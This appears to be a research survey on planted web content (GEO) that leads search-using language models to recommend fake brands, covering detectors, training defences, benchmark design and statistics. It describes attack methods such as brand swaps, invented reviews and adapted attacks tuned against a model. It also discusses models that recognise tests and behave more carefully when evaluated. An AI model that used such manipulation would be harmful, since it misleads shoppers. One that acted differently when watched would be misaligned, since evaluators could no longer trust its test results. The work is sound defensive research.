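A detector can separate manipulated text from clean text quite well on average and still fail to stop most of the harm. Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed this in *GEO-BENCH* with 729 items, mostly products, in lists of seven to ten. They changed one item's description at a time and measured its rise in a model's ranking as a share of the list's full length. In a list of ten, a gain of 0.18 is about 1.6 places.

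Their first filter was a language model that judged whether a description contained anything meant to influence a ranking. They set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 6% of the original descriptions. A second filter, which looked for promotional words, also flagged 6% of the originals. Whenever either filter flagged an edit, the original description replaced it, so the edit gained nothing.

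| How the description changed | Gain with no filter | Edits the judge flagged (%) | Gain left after the judge | Gain left after both filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated trials against the ranking model, written by Llama 8B | 0.179 | 60 | 0.074 | 0.054 |
| Repeated trials against the ranking model, written by Qwen 14B | 0.177 | 22 | 0.136 | 0.081 |
| Rewriting in several styles at once | 0.125 | 31 | 0.108 | 0.015 |
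| Added quotations | 0.105 | 76 | 0.020 | 0.007 |
| More authoritative tone | 0.083 | 10 | 0.078 | 0.043 |

The judge had a fairly high AUROC (0.88) for the edits in the second row, but at the chosen threshold it flagged only 22% of them, and 77% of the gain remained. If 100 of 1,000 descriptions were manipulated this way, the judge would flag 22 of them and 54 of the 900 honest ones, so most of the sellers it penalised would have done nothing wrong.

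Adding the keyword filter to the judge helped a lot against some edits, but together they flagged 10% of the originals. A threshold chosen for one shop also can't be safely reused for another. When Nimase and colleagues set the judge to flag 5% of originals on four datasets, it flagged 43% of originals on the fifth.

A filter of this kind removes the same text whichever model reads the list, so its benefit depends on how strongly that model would have reacted to the text. Before filtering, the combined rewriting gained 0.279 with the small Mistral-7B and 0.082 with GPT-4o-mini. Llama 8B is the only model for which Nimase and colleagues measured what remained after filtering, but the same filter probably helps Mistral more than GPT-4o-mini.

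### Is the detector looking for the right thing?

Language models write many manipulated pages, so a detector may learn to recognise AI writing instead of manipulation. To test for this, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 3,200 texts for *GEO-Flag*. The 1,200 honest texts include pages written by people, the same pages after a language model polished the grammar, and pages that a language model wrote from a summary. The other 2,000 were altered using eight kinds of GEO.

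The best existing detector, which counts words, had an F1 score of 0.880, compared with 0.770 for flagging every page. F1 combines the share of flagged pages that are optimised with the share of optimised pages that are flagged. The detector's flagging rate was also 56 percentage points higher for honest pages written by AI than for honest pages that began as human writing.

General-purpose chat models had the opposite weakness, so a more capable model is not necessarily better at detecting optimised pages. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, given no examples, each caught 98.7% of pages with one blatant type of optimisation, but Gemini caught only 3.7% and Haiku 7.4% of the pages that people had optimised by hand.

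Chu and colleagues did better by training a much smaller model on pairs of texts. The model had to score an optimised page clearly higher than its original, but score a page with polished grammar about the same as its original. This raised F1 from 0.862 to 0.944 and cut the gap in false-alarm rates between AI and human writing from 26 percentage points to 11. Because both texts in a pair start from the same page, the detector gains little by learning whether a human or an AI wrote it.

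They then ran their detection pipeline on 10,095 pages from search results for 1,000 real queries. It flagged 898 (8.9%), which they present as an estimate of how common GEO is. The true share may be well below that. The published scores imply that the detector wrongly flags about 4–7% of honest pages in the test collection. At the same error rate on the live web, around half or more of the 898 pages would be false alarms, and the true share would be about 2–5%. The estimate was higher for recently modified pages, reaching 16% for those from 2026, but recent pages also contain more AI writing, which the detector still flags too often.

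These detectors look for optimisation, so they can flag pages that are true, such as one where a seller has added accurate statistics about a good lunch box. They can also miss false pages that haven't been optimised, and would find almost nothing in FORGE's brand swaps.

### Training a model to keep its own answer

The remaining approach changes the model itself. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) introduces Knowledgeable-R1, which uses reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good answers). The model first answers a question from memory. Training then adds a passage, which may be right or wrong, and compares two kinds of answer to the same prompt: new ones that draw on the passage and the original ones from memory. The kind that is correct more often gets the larger reward. The method also softens the penalty for wrong answers from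 memory, so that the model doesn't learn to follow the passage every time.

The table averages the percentage of correct answers over three sets of questions. Here, "ordinary reinforcement learning" means rewarding correct answers without the comparison with memory.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, right passage | Qwen2.5-7B, wrong passage | Llama 3.1 8B, right passage | Llama 3.1 8B, wrong passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
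| None added | 69 | 11 | 68 | 21 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78 | 24 | 80 | 39 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 77 | 37 | 78 | 47 |

The method makes a model considerably harder to mislead, but when the passage is right, the model scores one or two points lower than it would with ordinary training. The abstract's claim of no loss with accurate passages is true only in comparison with the untrained model. Half of the training passages were wrong, far more than a shopper would usually meet, but the method still beat ordinary training on wrong passages when only 1% were wrong in training.

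The gains confirm that models often can produce the right answer but abandon it when a passage contradicts it. On questions that Qwen could answer from memory, it stayed correct despite a wrong passage 27% of the time before training and 78% afterwards. But a model has no memory of Tarnwick to check a review against. The training might therefore help a model list phones from real makers and do little to help it list new restaurants.

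For the same reason, the method could help more knowledgeable models more than less knowledgeable ones. The experiments showed similar patterns in models of 3 to 14 billion parameters but did not test the largest models. They also used quiz-like questions with one right answer. Nobody seems to have measured how often a model trained this way would reject a good new product.

### Taking the page down

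Removing planted text at its source lowers exposure for every assistant, whatever model it uses. After Zhang and colleagues released an early draft, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements realised that they were already a target and changed their rules. Luo and Chen mention a 2026 enforcement campaign by China's internet regulator. Neither study measures how much planted text such efforts remove.

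The speed of removal also matters, since Liu and colleagues found that Doubao kept citing their test articles for days after the team deleted them. Zhang and colleagues cite one editor whose hundreds of fake articles on Russian history escaped the notice of Chinese Wikipedia's moderators for more than a decade.

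## Designing a fair comparison between models

If a larger model names Tarnwick, the invented lunch-box brand, more often than a smaller one does, we can attribute the difference to capability only if the models don't differ in anything else that affects the answer. Neither of the two large comparisons meets that condition. FORGE gave every model the same pages, but its models from the same family come from different versions. SearchGEO included models from the same family that were released around the same time, but each model ran its own searches and so read different pages.

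### What else can differ

In all three of FORGE's sibling pairs, the larger model also has the higher version number, so size and release date change together. Adding more such pairs wouldn't separate their effects. Even if size makes no difference, the newer, larger model will look harder to mislead if its developer has recently trained its models to be more skeptical of web pages, and easier to mislead if the developer has trained them to rely more on search results. SearchGEO's Gemini models give a rough idea of how much a new version can matter. Gemini 3.5 Flash was harder to mislead than the older Gemini 3 Flash, and the improvement was more than half as large as the gap between Gemini 3 Flash and the higher-tier Gemini 3.1 Pro.

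Reasoning mode can create a trend in the same way. In FORGE, turning it on made two small models easier to mislead. If it has that effect on other models, a study that compared a large model with reasoning on to a small one with it off would find a gap even if the two were equally easy to mislead with the same setting. Researchers can't always match the settings. Caville and colleagues set output randomness to zero for Claude Haiku 4.5, but Claude Sonnet 5 doesn't accept that setting and ran with adaptive thinking, in which the amount of reasoning varies with the task.

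The language of the test matters because a model that reads Chinese poorly may seem sceptical only because it missed a brand on a Chinese page. Luo and Chen note that the three models whose rates rose most in English come from developers that don't emphasise Chinese in training. The pattern isn't consistent, since GPT-5.4 shares a developer with one of the three and its rate hardly changed. But if small models read Chinese worse than large ones, a test in Chinese alone could make large models look more susceptible when they are only better at reading Chinese.

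Knowledge of the local market could favour models from one country. Chinese developers may well have more text about Shenzhen restaurants than American developers do, but FORGE shows no clear home advantage. The five Chinese models named the fake restaurant in 85% of answers about Shenzhen, compared with 79% for the other seven models. For San Francisco, the rates were 92% and 83%. The two groups differ in size and much else, so there could still be a small advantage.

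The software around a model affects how it reads the pages that the search backend returns. Chen and colleagues moved three models from a plain search loop into OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, with its default instructions. DeepSeek V4 Flash's rate fell from 20.1% to 12.9%, while Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 31.4% to 34.1%, so the gap between the same two models nearly doubled. Against one forged authority, Gemini did 32 percentage points worse in OpenClaw and DeepSeek did 11 points better. Smaller changes in wording seem to matter less, since rewording the prompts in Luo and Chen's reruns changed the rates no more than changing the random seed did.

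Filtering by the model's provider is harder to rule out. A company that hosts a model can add software that removes suspicious text before the model reads it or blocks an answer afterwards. Researchers who run an open-weights model themselves have no such filter unless they add one. If the most capable models are also the most heavily filtered, they will look more resistant than they are. FORGE's scoring could add to the error, because a blocked answer doesn't contain the fake brand, so it counts as a success. A fair test would record blocked and empty answers separately and include open models that run without a filter.

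An attack tuned on one model can also make that model look worse than the others. In SIREN, for example, edits tuned on Haiku usually failed on Sonnet. A milder version of the problem arises when a model from one of the tested families writes the planted text. In FORGE, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the added paragraphs and invented reviews, and Gemini 3.1 Pro named the promoted brand most often of the twelve models when given the paragraphs. Models may find text from their own family more persuasive. This can't fully explain the result, since Gemini 3 Flash rarely named the brand when given the same paragraphs, but FORGE reports no check with text by another writer.

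### Yardsticks of capability

Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) left closed models out of their study of size, *On the Limits of Scale*, because parameter count is usually known only for open models. They compared 19 open vision-language models, which answer questions about images, from four families. They found 375 cases in which a smaller model did clearly better on one kind of question than a larger one from the same family. Even for open models, parameter count can mean all the parameters or only those the model uses for each token. When they left out models that use only some of their parameters for each token, 193 cases remained.

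Product tier can be used to rank closed models, but it reflects price and speed as well as ability, and one company's cheap model may be more capable than another's expensive one. A benchmark index, such as Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, allows comparisons between companies by combining results from many benchmarks into a single score. The score is only meaningful here if it comes from the same reasoning setting as the test of planted content. It can also hide large differences between skills. The largest models in the families that Saxena and colleagues tested usually had the best or nearly the best overall scores, but on a jigsaw task, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters got 84% right while one in the same family with 30 billion got 60%.

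Of these measures, knowledge of the market is the closest to the proposed mechanism, because a model that can name good lunch boxes can compare Tarnwick with them. FORGE offers a rough measure of this knowledge for its six open models, which is the share of the real brands a model recommended that it also named without web pages.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Recommended real brands also named from memory (%) | Fooled rate (%) |
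|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,600 | 30 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 | 36 | 36.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 | 38 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 | 37 | 45.8 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | about 9 | 21 | 73.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B Reasoning | 8 | 27 | 73.8 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro ranks first of the six models by total parameters but fourth by the number of brands it remembers, and it also ranks fourth in resistance to being misled. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is the second-largest by total parameters and the smallest by parameters used per token, yet it ranks second in resistance.

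Ranking the models by remembered brands matches their ranking by resistance most closely, with only neighbouring models swapped. But the match is partly circular, because a model that relies heavily on the pages will recommend more real brands it couldn't name from memory and will also recommend the fake one more often. The measure therefore mixes a model's knowledge with its reliance on the pages. A better measure would be a quiz about the market, given without web pages and scored against outside data such as sales figures.

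The ranking of models depends on the metric, so a study should choose its main metric before collecting any answers. Otherwise, with five metrics and a dozen models, researchers can probably find one metric that shows the trend they expected.

### A design that separates the causes

A factorial design tests every combination of the factors that might matter, so researchers can measure the effect of each one while holding the others fixed. The first step is to choose several sizes of model from one family and generation. Two sizes aren't enough, because any difference between them will look like a trend. Saxena and colleagues found that performance went both up and down with size in 87% of the family and question-type combinations where a smaller model had beaten a larger one. They also warn that models sold under one family name may differ in training data and alignment, the training that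 shapes a model's behaviour. Comparing models within a family therefore removes only some of the confounders.

The second step is to run each model with reasoning on and off under the same output limit, which should be high enough for a long reasoning trace and a full answer. FORGE allowed 8,192 tokens and SearchGEO only 4,096, which could cut off a model that reasons at length.

The third step is to choose a familiar market, such as phones, and an unfamiliar one, such as recently opened restaurants. The knowledge quiz can confirm that the models know more about the first. The two markets should also have about the same number of real brands per set of pages, unlike dining and phones in FORGE.

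The fourth step is to save ten pages for each query and prepare several versions of them. One version stays clean, and the others contain the brand-name swap, the added paragraph and the invented review. The planted text should come from outside the tested model families, or two models should each write half. Every model then reads the same versions in the same order. Luo and Chen stored a digital fingerprint of each prompt with its answer, so others can check that two models received the same text.

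| Factor | Levels | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Models from one family and generation | 4 |
| Reasoning | Off, on | 2 |
| Market | Familiar, unfamiliar | 2 |
| Pages | None, clean, name swap, added paragraph, invented review | 5 |

Multiplying the levels gives 4 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 80 cells. With 50 queries per market, each model answers 50 queries in each cell, for a total of 4,000 answers. Running everything three times to measure random variation brings the total to 12,000. FORGE's main test had 2,700 answers, so this study would be larger but still practical. Covering three model families would take 36,000 answers.

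The main practical constraint is prompt length. In SIREN, Haiku processed about 104,000 tokens per call with nine or ten full pages in the prompt. At that rate, the 9,600 answers that use web pages would take about a billion tokens per model family. Researchers could shorten the pages, as long as they did so the same way for every model and kept the planted text.

The clean pages show how often a model names the fake brand by coincidence. Seven of the 80 invented names in FORGE matched an existing company, place or ordinary phrase. The clean answers also show whether a resistant model still gives useful advice. A few extra queries could include a real brand that launched after the models' training and appears on three honest pages. A model that rejects both this brand and Tarnwick is avoiding everything new rather than detecting manipulation.

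The main design should keep the number of planted pages fixed, for example at three, and a smaller design should vary it, because this number has a large effect. When Chen and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash one, two or three sources that seemed independent, it endorsed the product in 39%, 55% and 77% of cases, respectively. Repeating the same source made almost no difference. Testing three numbers of pages in the main design would raise the number of cells with planted text from 48 to 144.

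This would give twelve curves per model family, one for each combination of reasoning, market and attack, each covering four model sizes. The strong form of the claim predicts that most curves rise with size, while the weak form predicts only that they don't dependably fall. If the curves fell for phones and rose for restaurants, whether more capable models are easier to mislead would depend on the market, and a single average wouldn't show that.

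### Frozen replay and live search

Frozen replay makes this design possible, but the model has to answer from ten saved pages and can't search again, as an assistant normally could. With live search, a capable model might find an independent test of lunch boxes and drop Tarnwick. The saved pages also go out of date, and a later model's training data may cover products that the pages don't mention.

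Live search includes these abilities, but each model reads different pages, and the pages change from day to day. SearchGEO combined saved results with live follow-up searches, so the models that searched most also received the most clean text. A sealed archive would be fairer. Researchers could save several thousand pages on each market, plant their text in a few of them, and let every model search the archive as often as it liked. They could then compare both how well the models search and how they judge what they find, and anyone could repeat the test.

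Companies differ in whether they allow replay through their own search tools. A researcher must be able to save the exact text that the tool extracts from a page and feed an edited version back as a search result rather than in the user's message. When Caville and colleagues checked in September 2026, Anthropic allowed both. OpenAI's web search didn't reveal the extracted pages or accept a researcher's own results. Google's tool for reading web addresses didn't reveal the pages either, and a separate Google feature accepted supplied facts but not captured pages. SIREN therefore covers only Claude models, and even the two it covers used different versions of the search tool.

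FORGE avoided this restriction by putting the pages in the prompt, which works with any model. The drawback is that a model may give more weight to text in its prompt than to text from a search tool, and that difference may vary between developers. Researchers could check this with a small experiment that gives a Claude model the same pages both ways.

Captured text differs from the live page. The 110 pages in SIREN contained only one raw HTML tag in total and no HTML comments, so an attack that hides text in comments would have had nowhere to put it. An attack that succeeds in replay can also fail on the web. Caville and colleagues cite recent work by Yin and others, which found that text that fools a model when supplied directly may not get through a search engine's retrieval and ranking.

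Outside researchers can't replay saved pages in hosted research products such as OpenAI Deep Research, and Zhang and colleagues ruled out the alternative of planting text on the live web. The products' developers could run tests on saved pages themselves or give outside researchers a way to insert them. Until they do, researchers can compare the models inside these products but not the products as a whole.

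### Fixed attacks and adapted attacks

A fixed attack shows every model the same planted text. It measures how the models respond to an ordinary seller, who posts a review without knowing which assistant will read it. An adapted attack changes the text after each failure until it works or the attempts run out, which measures how well a model resists someone targeting it specifically.

A low success rate for a fixed attack may only mean that the attack didn't suit the model. GPT-5.4 never named the fake brand when FORGE added a paragraph to real pages, but did so in 69% of answers when the whole review was invented. Luo and Chen didn't try to optimise their attacks, and they describe their rates as lower bounds. The same problem arises with other kinds of attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against commands and other malicious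 prompts. Attacks adapted to each defence beat most of them, although the original papers for many of them had reported almost no successful attacks.

With adapted attacks, the comparison depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. On SIREN's first two questions, attacks had succeeded in 39% of Haiku trials and 4% of Sonnet trials after five attempts, a ratio of nine to one. After twenty attempts, they had succeeded in 61% and 26%, a ratio of just over two to one. The two models read different pages, so these aren't clean estimates of their resistance, but they show that comparing models at only one number of attempts can exaggerate or understate a difference.

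A fair adapted test gives every model the same attacker, the same number of attempts and the same feedback. SIREN used Sonnet 5 to write the edits against both models, so Sonnet was attacking a copy of itself in one of the two cases. It may have been unusually good at guessing what would persuade that copy, or unusually bad at trying approaches outside its own habits. A second attacker from another developer would show whether this made a difference.

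Once researchers have found edits that work, they should test each one on every model, using the same pages and new sessions. With four model sizes, this gives a four-by-four table of the model each edit was tuned on and the model it was tested on. If edits tuned on the largest model also fool the smaller ones, but edits tuned on the smaller ones don't fool the largest, the largest model is harder to mislead. If each edit works mainly on the model it was tuned on, the models have different weaknesses and can't be ranked simply.

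Adapted attacks take too many calls and tokens to run in all 80 cells. SIREN's 124 trials took 4,850 calls and 444 million tokens. It makes sense to run adapted attacks on a small sample of queries and use fixed attacks for the main comparison, since most sellers can't tune a page to one model.

### When a model recognises the test

A more capable model may also be better at noticing that it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell records of tests from records of real use. The strongest models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. If such models are more careful when they suspect a test, they will be fooled less often in tests than in ordinary use. They would then look safer than they are, and the comparison could miss a real increase in susceptibility with size.

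With frozen replay, a model may realize it is being tested because the pages are all several months old, the prompt is bare, and three sites give glowing praise to a brand that appears nowhere else. If it rejects Tarnwick because the exercise looks artificial, it won't protect a shopper on the live web. Suspicion of the pages themselves is useful to shoppers, as when Sonnet 4.6 warned in SearchGEO that several sources might be coordinated, because the model could give the same warning about real planted reviews.

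Reading the reasoning traces can reveal some cases where a model recognised a test, but a model may not write this down, and many closed models don't show their full traces. Luo and Chen had the traces of six open models but don't report searching them for remarks about being tested.

Researchers could check this more directly by varying how realistic the test looks while keeping the planted text the same. One version could use FORGE's bare prompt, and another could place the same pages inside a normal assistant, with an earlier conversation about school lunches and a budget, and give the invented brand, Tarnwick, its own website and a few lukewarm reviews in the archive. Because the website and reviews also change the evidence, researchers should add them separately, after the conversation. If the largest model names Tarnwick more often as the setting becomes more realistic and the smallest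 doesn't, the bare test probably made the largest model look harder to mislead than it is.

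## Scoring and statistics

A test of several model sizes produces thousands of shopping lists. Researchers need a rule for deciding which lists show that the model was misled, and a way to tell whether a gap between two models is larger than chance would produce. Either choice can change whether larger models appear easier to mislead.

### Mention, endorsement, first place

Suppose a model reads ten pages about lunch boxes, some of which praise Tarnwick, an invented brand. A mention of Tarnwick anywhere in the answer is the weakest sign that the planted text worked. A recommendation is stronger evidence, and ranking Tarnwick first is stronger still. The planted text can also change how the model ranks the real brands, even if the answer never mentions Tarnwick.

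Mentions are the easiest to count. FORGE's program searches for the fake brand's name only in the answer the user sees, so a model that considers the brand in its reasoning trace but leaves it out of the answer doesn't count as fooled. Counting endorsements requires a person or another model to read each answer, and either can make mistakes.

First place matters most to a shopper who buys the first product listed. Luo and Chen found that the fake brand came first in 57% of fooled answers and in the top three in 84%. The choice of measure can also change which of two Claude models looks worse. Claude Opus 4.7 named the fake brand for slightly fewer products than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but put it first for slightly more (32% against 30%). Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

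To find a shift without a mention, researchers have to compare each answer with the same model's answer from clean pages, as SearchGEO did when it measured silent drift. FORGE's name swap is a poor test for this because it removes a real brand from three pages, and that brand may fall in the ranking only because the model has less to read about it. The added paragraph leaves the real brands in place and would give a cleaner result. Researchers would also need two runs with clean pages, since a model's ranking may change a little from run to run.

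### Checks on FORGE's scoring

A program that matches names can wrongly count an answer that contains the fake name by coincidence or one that warns against the brand.

In Luo and Chen's checks, fake names appeared by coincidence in 0.30% of answers given without web pages and in none of the 275 answers based on clean pages. Allowing for sampling error, the true rates could be as high as 0.69% without pages and 1.38% with clean pages, both far below the lowest fooled rate of 13.3%.

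These limits are for all twelve models combined. The clean-page check covered only about 23 answers per model, and the check without pages covered 55 for each closed model. With 55 answers, a single closed model's true rate could be as high as 6.5–9.6%, which is closer to Gemini 3 Flash's 13.3% but still below it.

Warnings don't seem to be a problem in the main test, where 99.0% of fooled answers put the fake brand in the recommended list. But Luo and Chen's search for warning phrases could have missed a warning in unusual words.

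Having people read a random sample of the fooled answers would cover that gap. If they read 100 and found no warnings, the true share with warnings would probably be below 4%. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample. It is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It also tells evaluators to define what they are measuring beforehand, and warns that automation favours whatever a machine can score easily. The guidance was written for tests of ability and excludes tests of how models tend to behave, but the advice fits planted content well, because a program can count mentions of Tarnwick much more easily than it can judge whether an answer would persuade someone to buy it.

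Luo and Chen also checked how much the choice of which real brand to replace depended on the reviewer. A second reviewer looked at 300 of the 2,250 pages and chose the same brand on 226 (75.3%), so another reviewer would have edited about a quarter of the pages differently. This disagreement doesn't seem to explain why some markets had high fooled rates, because those markets weren't the ones where the reviewers disagreed most.

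Luo and Chen repeated the test on 75 products with Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral, using two other system prompts, two other wordings of the question and three runs with random sampling. No change moved the fooled rate by more than 8 percentage points, or six products. Changing the system prompt moved it by at most 4 points, and rewording the question by at most 5.3. This is reassuring for these two small models, but Luo and Chen didn't repeat the check on a closed model.

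All three sampled runs gave a higher rate than the default run for Qwen and a lower rate for Ministral. In the default run, the model always picks the most likely next token, which reduces random variation but can also change the result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against reducing randomness just to get steadier scores.

Suppose one model would name Tarnwick 45% of the time for every product and another 55% of the time. If each made a single choice per product and always took the likelier option, their fooled rates would be 0% and 100%. Real answers involve many choices and products differ, so the distortion is usually smaller. Miller recommends asking each question several times and averaging the scores. In his example, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half. Repeated answers can't reduce it by more than two-thirds,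 because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

### How wide the error bars are

FORGE's 225 products are a sample of everything people might shop for, so another sample would have given somewhat different rates. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If researchers repeated a test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate.

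For a fooled rate *p* from *n* answers, the Wilson interval is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

| Result in FORGE | Products with the fake brand | Fooled rate (%) | Wilson interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, all products | 30 of 225 | 13.3 | 9.5–18.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, all products | 91 of 225 | 40.4 | 34.2–47.0 |
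| Gemini 3.1 Pro, phones and computers | 3 of 15 | 20.0 | 7–45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, home appliances | 0 of 15 | 0.0 | 0–20 |

The first two intervals are far apart, so the overall gap between the Gemini models is clear. A single category has too few answers to estimate the rate precisely. Three fake brands in fifteen answers about phones could come from a model that is rarely fooled on that topic or from one that is fooled almost half the time.

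Miller recommends a simpler interval, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It works well for large samples but is unreliable when a model is almost never fooled. Sonnet 4.6 endorsed the target in none of SearchGEO's 264 attacked cases, so the simple formula gives an interval of 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval is 0% to 1.4%. GPT-5.4-mini, with two failures, has a Wilson interval of 0.2% to 2.7%, so these results don't show which of the two models is safer.

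In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested such formulas on 80,000 simulated data sets with 3 to 100 questions each. The simple intervals were too narrow. Even with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, which starts from an assumption about which rates are plausible and updates it with the results. If every rate is equally plausible at the start, the Bayesian interval for 3 out of 15 is 7–46%, almost the same as Wilson's.

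All of these formulas assume that the answers are independent. SearchGEO's 264 cases come from 44 questions, each attacked in six ways, and a model that resists one attack on a question may be more likely to resist the others. Miller found that accounting for this kind of grouping tripled the uncertainty on one reading test, where several questions shared a passage. If Sonnet's six answers to each question always agreed, SearchGEO would have only 44 independent results, and Sonnet's upper limit would be 8% instead of 1.4%. The correct limit is between these two figures.

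### Comparing answers product by product

When two models answer the same questions, researchers can compare their results product by product. The share of models fooled ranges from nearly all to hardly any depending on the product, and pairing removes much of that variation from the comparison. The method works equally well for one model with two settings, as in FORGE's test of Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on and off.

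| | Fooled without reasoning | Not fooled without reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled with reasoning | 75 | 53 | 128 |
| Not fooled with reasoning | 12 | 85 | 97 |
| Total | 87 | 138 | 225 |

McNemar's test uses only the 65 products on which the two runs disagreed, because the other 160 can't show which setting is worse. It treats each disagreement as a coin toss and calculates how often chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 53 to 12.

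Pairing also narrows the confidence interval for the 18-point gap to about 6.6 percentage points either way. If Luo and Chen had tested each setting on a different set of 225 products, the margin would have been about 9.1 points.

The paper doesn't report paired tables for the sibling models, but the totals are enough to establish that the test can't show a significant difference between Opus and Sonnet. Opus named the fake brand for 107 products and Sonnet for 112. The evidence for a difference would be strongest if they disagreed on only five products, all in the same direction. Chance would produce a split that uneven 6.25% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance, and any further disagreements would weaken the evidence.

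The differences in the other two pairs are statistically significant even under the least favourable assumption, that no product fooled both siblings. Of the 121 products on which the Gemini models disagreed, 91 would then have fooled only Gemini 3.1 Pro and 30 only Gemini 3 Flash, a gap that chance would produce less than once in a million tests. Of the 173 on which the Qwen models disagreed, 103 would have fooled only Qwen3.5-9B and 70 only Qwen3.6-27B, a gap that chance would produce about 1.5% of the time. The larger model did worse in the Gemini pair and better in the Qwen pair. Chance is unlikely to explain either gap, but the difference in versions could.

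Miller gives a formula for how many questions a comparison needs. The table applies it to two models that disagree on 20% of products, which is reasonable because the models in FORGE's two reasoning comparisons disagreed on 17% and 29%. A test of each size in the table would detect the gap listed for it 80% of the time.

| Products | Smallest gap that the test would usually find (pp) |
|---|---|
| 15 | 32 |
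| 50 | 18 |
| 225 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 4 |
| 4,000 | 2 |

The figure for 15 products is rough because the formula assumes a large sample. Even so, only very large differences would show clearly within a single FORGE category, and a study with 50 queries per market would have to combine results across conditions to detect modest ones.

### Why twelve models are few

Testing more products makes the estimate of each model's fooled rate more precise, but the evidence for a claim about capability in general depends on how many different models the researchers tested.

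Researchers usually measure such a trend with a rank correlation. They rank the models by capability and again by fooled rate, then calculate how well the two orders match, on a scale from −1 to 1. With twelve models, the correlation has to reach about 0.59 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were a moderate 0.4, a study with twelve models would find a significant result only about a quarter of the time. A study would need about 50 models to find one 80% of the time.

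Models from the same developer share training data and methods, so they provide less independent evidence than unrelated models would. FORGE's twelve models come from seven developers. If each developer's models were so alike that they counted as one, the threshold would rise to about 0.79.

FORGE tested twelve models, too few to show whether a model's rank in one language predicts its rank in the other. For the three matching categories, the correlation between the models' ranks in Chinese and in English is only about 0.16, but the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7.

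In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) studied language models as forecasters and measured capability with Epoch AI's index. One of their main results was a correlation of −0.42 across 28 models, with an interval from −0.72 to −0.02. The interval nearly reached zero even though the study had more than twice as many models as FORGE. To check whether related models explained the trend, they repeated the analysis leaving out each developer in turn, and then with only one model from each line of releases. The trend remained in both cases.

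### Putting all the answers in one analysis

A mixed-effects logistic model uses every answer in a study at once while keeping track of which answers belong together. For language model *m*, product *p* and attack *a*, a simple version is

log-odds of naming the fake brand = β₀ + β₁ × capability*ₘ* + α*ₐ* + *u*ₘ + *v*ₚ

β₀ sets the starting level and α*ₐ* is the effect of the attack, such as a swapped name or an invented review. The term *v*ₚ allows some products, such as restaurants, to fool every model more often than others do. The term *u*ₘ allows a language model to be more or less gullible than its capability would predict. The strong form of the claim says that β₁ is above zero. If β₁ were 0.2, for example, each extra point of capability would multiply the odds of naming Tarnwick by about 1.22.

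The *u*ₘ term makes the margin of error reflect the number of models tested. A study of three families with four sizes each might collect 36,000 answers from only twelve models. Without *u*ₘ, the analysis would treat those answers as 36,000 independent pieces of evidence about capability, and its margin of error would be far too small. Researchers can add a similar term for each family. They can also let β₁ differ between attacks, which FORGE's results suggest is necessary, since Opus and Sonnet were about level on swapped names and 54 points apart on added paragraphs.

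*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recent guidance from the US standards agency NIST, uses results from 22 language models on three benchmarks to argue for mixed models. It separates accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy on similar questions in general. Two language models can differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions without differing significantly on similar questions in general. Whether capable models are easier to mislead is a question about shopping in general, so the wider uncertainty is the right one to report. According to NIST, mixed models often estimate this uncertainty more precisely than simple averages do, but they rely on more assumptions.

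They can also show where the variation comes from. A model that names Tarnwick in 40% of answers might do so every time for 40% of products, or 40% of the time for every product. Only in the first case could a developer reduce the rate by finding out what those products have in common. Researchers have to ask each question more than once to tell these cases apart. Britain's AI Security Institute has released a Bayesian framework, HiBayES, for data with this structure.

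Comparing many models also produces false positives. FORGE's twelve models form 66 pairs. If all twelve were equally easy to mislead, about three pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of the 66 pairs would need a p-value below 0.08%. The gap between the two Gemini models easily meets that threshold. The Qwen gap, with a worst-case p-value of 1.5%, does not, but it would be significant if the researchers had planned only the three sibling comparisons, for which the threshold is 1.7%. Luo and Chen report neither a mixed model nor a correction for multiple comparisons.

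### Telling fake brands from new ones

A model that rejected every unfamiliar brand would have a fooled rate of zero, so a low rate alone doesn't show that a model judges brands well.

Suppose researchers test two models on fake brands and on genuine brands that launched after the models' training. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts fake brands (%) | 40 | 13 |
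| Accepts genuine new brands (%) | 90 | 40 |
| d-prime | 1.5 | 0.9 |

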